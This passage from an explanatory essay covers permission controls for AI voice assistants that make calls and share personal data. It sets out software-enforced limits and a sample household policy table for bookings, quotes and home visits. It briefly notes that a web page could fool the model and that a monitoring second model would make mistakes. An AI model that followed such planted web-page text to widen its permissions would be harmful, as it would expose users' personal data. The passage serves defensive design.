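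If the rule is a software limit, the program doesn't pass the date to the model until the user approves, so the agent can't disclose it before then, even if the receptionist insists. Tabflows' card works this way, and so does OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI says keeps the card details from both the dot and the business. Tom's Guide makes the same distinction when it warns users that a privacy instruction doesn't restrict what a dot can access.

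The software can check actions as well as data. Before the phone tool dials, a program compares the number the model supplied with the one the user approved and blocks the call if they differ. Wu and colleagues would similarly put their permission predictor in the software around the model, where the model has no direct access to it, so that a web page that fooled the model would not change the permissions.

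But software can't enforce a limit if it can't tell when the limit has been broken. A program can easily compare two phone numbers, but it can't easily tell whether "yes, that's fine" accepts a $40 charge or only confirms the spelling of a name. A second language model could monitor the call for unauthorized promises, but it would make mistakes too, and the receptionist might have booked the slot by the time it flagged a problem. So once a call has started, keeping to a limit such as "between seven and eight" depends mostly on the model following its instructions. The company can reduce the harm when the model fails to follow them by withholding card numbers, addresses and dates of birth that the call doesn't need.

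### A sample policy for a household assistant

The policy below is the author's illustration, and no company has published or tested it. It is for an assistant that serves one household in the United States and can make calls, send messages and place orders.

| Situation | What the assistant may do | What the user must see |
|---|---|---|
| Opening-hours enquiry | Call without asking, up to five times a day | Afterwards: the business, the number and the answer |
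| Table booking | Call after she approves a plan | Beforehand: the restaurant, its number, the party size, the range of times, the name and contact number it will give, and the highest charge it may accept |
| Quote that requires a date of birth | Call after she approves that detail for that company | Beforehand: the company, its number and where the assistant found it, whose date it will give, the date itself, and the reason |
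| Stranger's visit to the home | Ask about each visit before it gives the address or agrees to a time | Beforehand: who is coming and why, the time, the exact address details it will send, the price, and the latest time to cancel |
| Unanswered request for approval | Take no step that needed approval | In the request: the deadline and what happens if she doesn't answer |

Asking the user before a call about opening hours would take more of their attention than it saves, since a wrong answer usually means a wasted trip at worst. The software gives the voice agent no personal data for these calls, so the agent can disclose little. The daily limit prevents one user from having the assistant call 80 restaurants. The phone tool dials only business landlines that aren't emergency lines, because federal law requires consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones. If a restaurant employee mentions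 that one table is left, the assistant can't book it, so it thanks the employee and sends the user a booking plan to approve.

Booking a restaurant table commits the user to something, so the assistant shows her the plan first. If her request already contained all the details, it counts as approval. The spending limit is zero unless she changes it, so the assistant can't pay a deposit. Most wrong bookings are easy to correct with another call, so she can safely approve a range of times instead of one. The assistant asks the restaurant to text her a confirmation so that she can spot a mistake, such as a misheard day.

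Suppose a woman's assistant calls an insurer for a quote, and the insurer won't price a policy without her date of birth. Her standing permission to request quotes doesn't cover sharing it because, unlike a card number, it can't be replaced if stolen. The assistant first asks whether the insurer will give an estimate based on age alone. If not, it ends the call and asks her for approval. The request shows the date because the assistant may have stored the wrong one, or her husband's. If the date is his, he has to approve it. The software gives the date to the voice agent for that one call and removes it afterwards. If the insurer then asks for a driver's license number, the assistant needs another approval.

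The assistant asks the user before arranging each home visit, whether by phone, message or web form, and however many other visits the user has approved. Nobody can take back an address once it has been shared, and the user is likely to catch more problems by reviewing a visit than by reviewing a call. If someone else will be home alone when a plumber arrives, that person also sees the request. A cleaner who comes every week is no longer a stranger, so the user can give standing permission for her visits.

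Software holds back any outgoing message that contains the address or an entry code until the user approves the visit. The software would miss a description such as "the blue house opposite the school", so the assistant is also told not to describe where the home is. On the day of the visit, the assistant checks with the user again before telling a visitor that anyone is home.

Except in emergencies, the assistant treats an unanswered request for approval as a no. It sends one reminder before the deadline and meanwhile continues with steps that need no approval, such as looking for other restaurants. A household can also name a second adult who may approve table bookings, but not the release of someone else's date of birth. This would help a nurse who can't look at her phone during a shift.

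Late answers also need a rule. If the user doesn't approve a visit planned for between eight and ten until half past nine, the assistant asks the visitor whether he can still come and shows the user the new time before sending the address.

The assistant also has to ask for approval early enough. Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot not to send nonurgent notifications between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. If a clinic gives out its appointments at 8 a.m., an assistant with that rule has to ask before 8 p.m. the day before. Otherwise, it will send the request just as the first callers get through.
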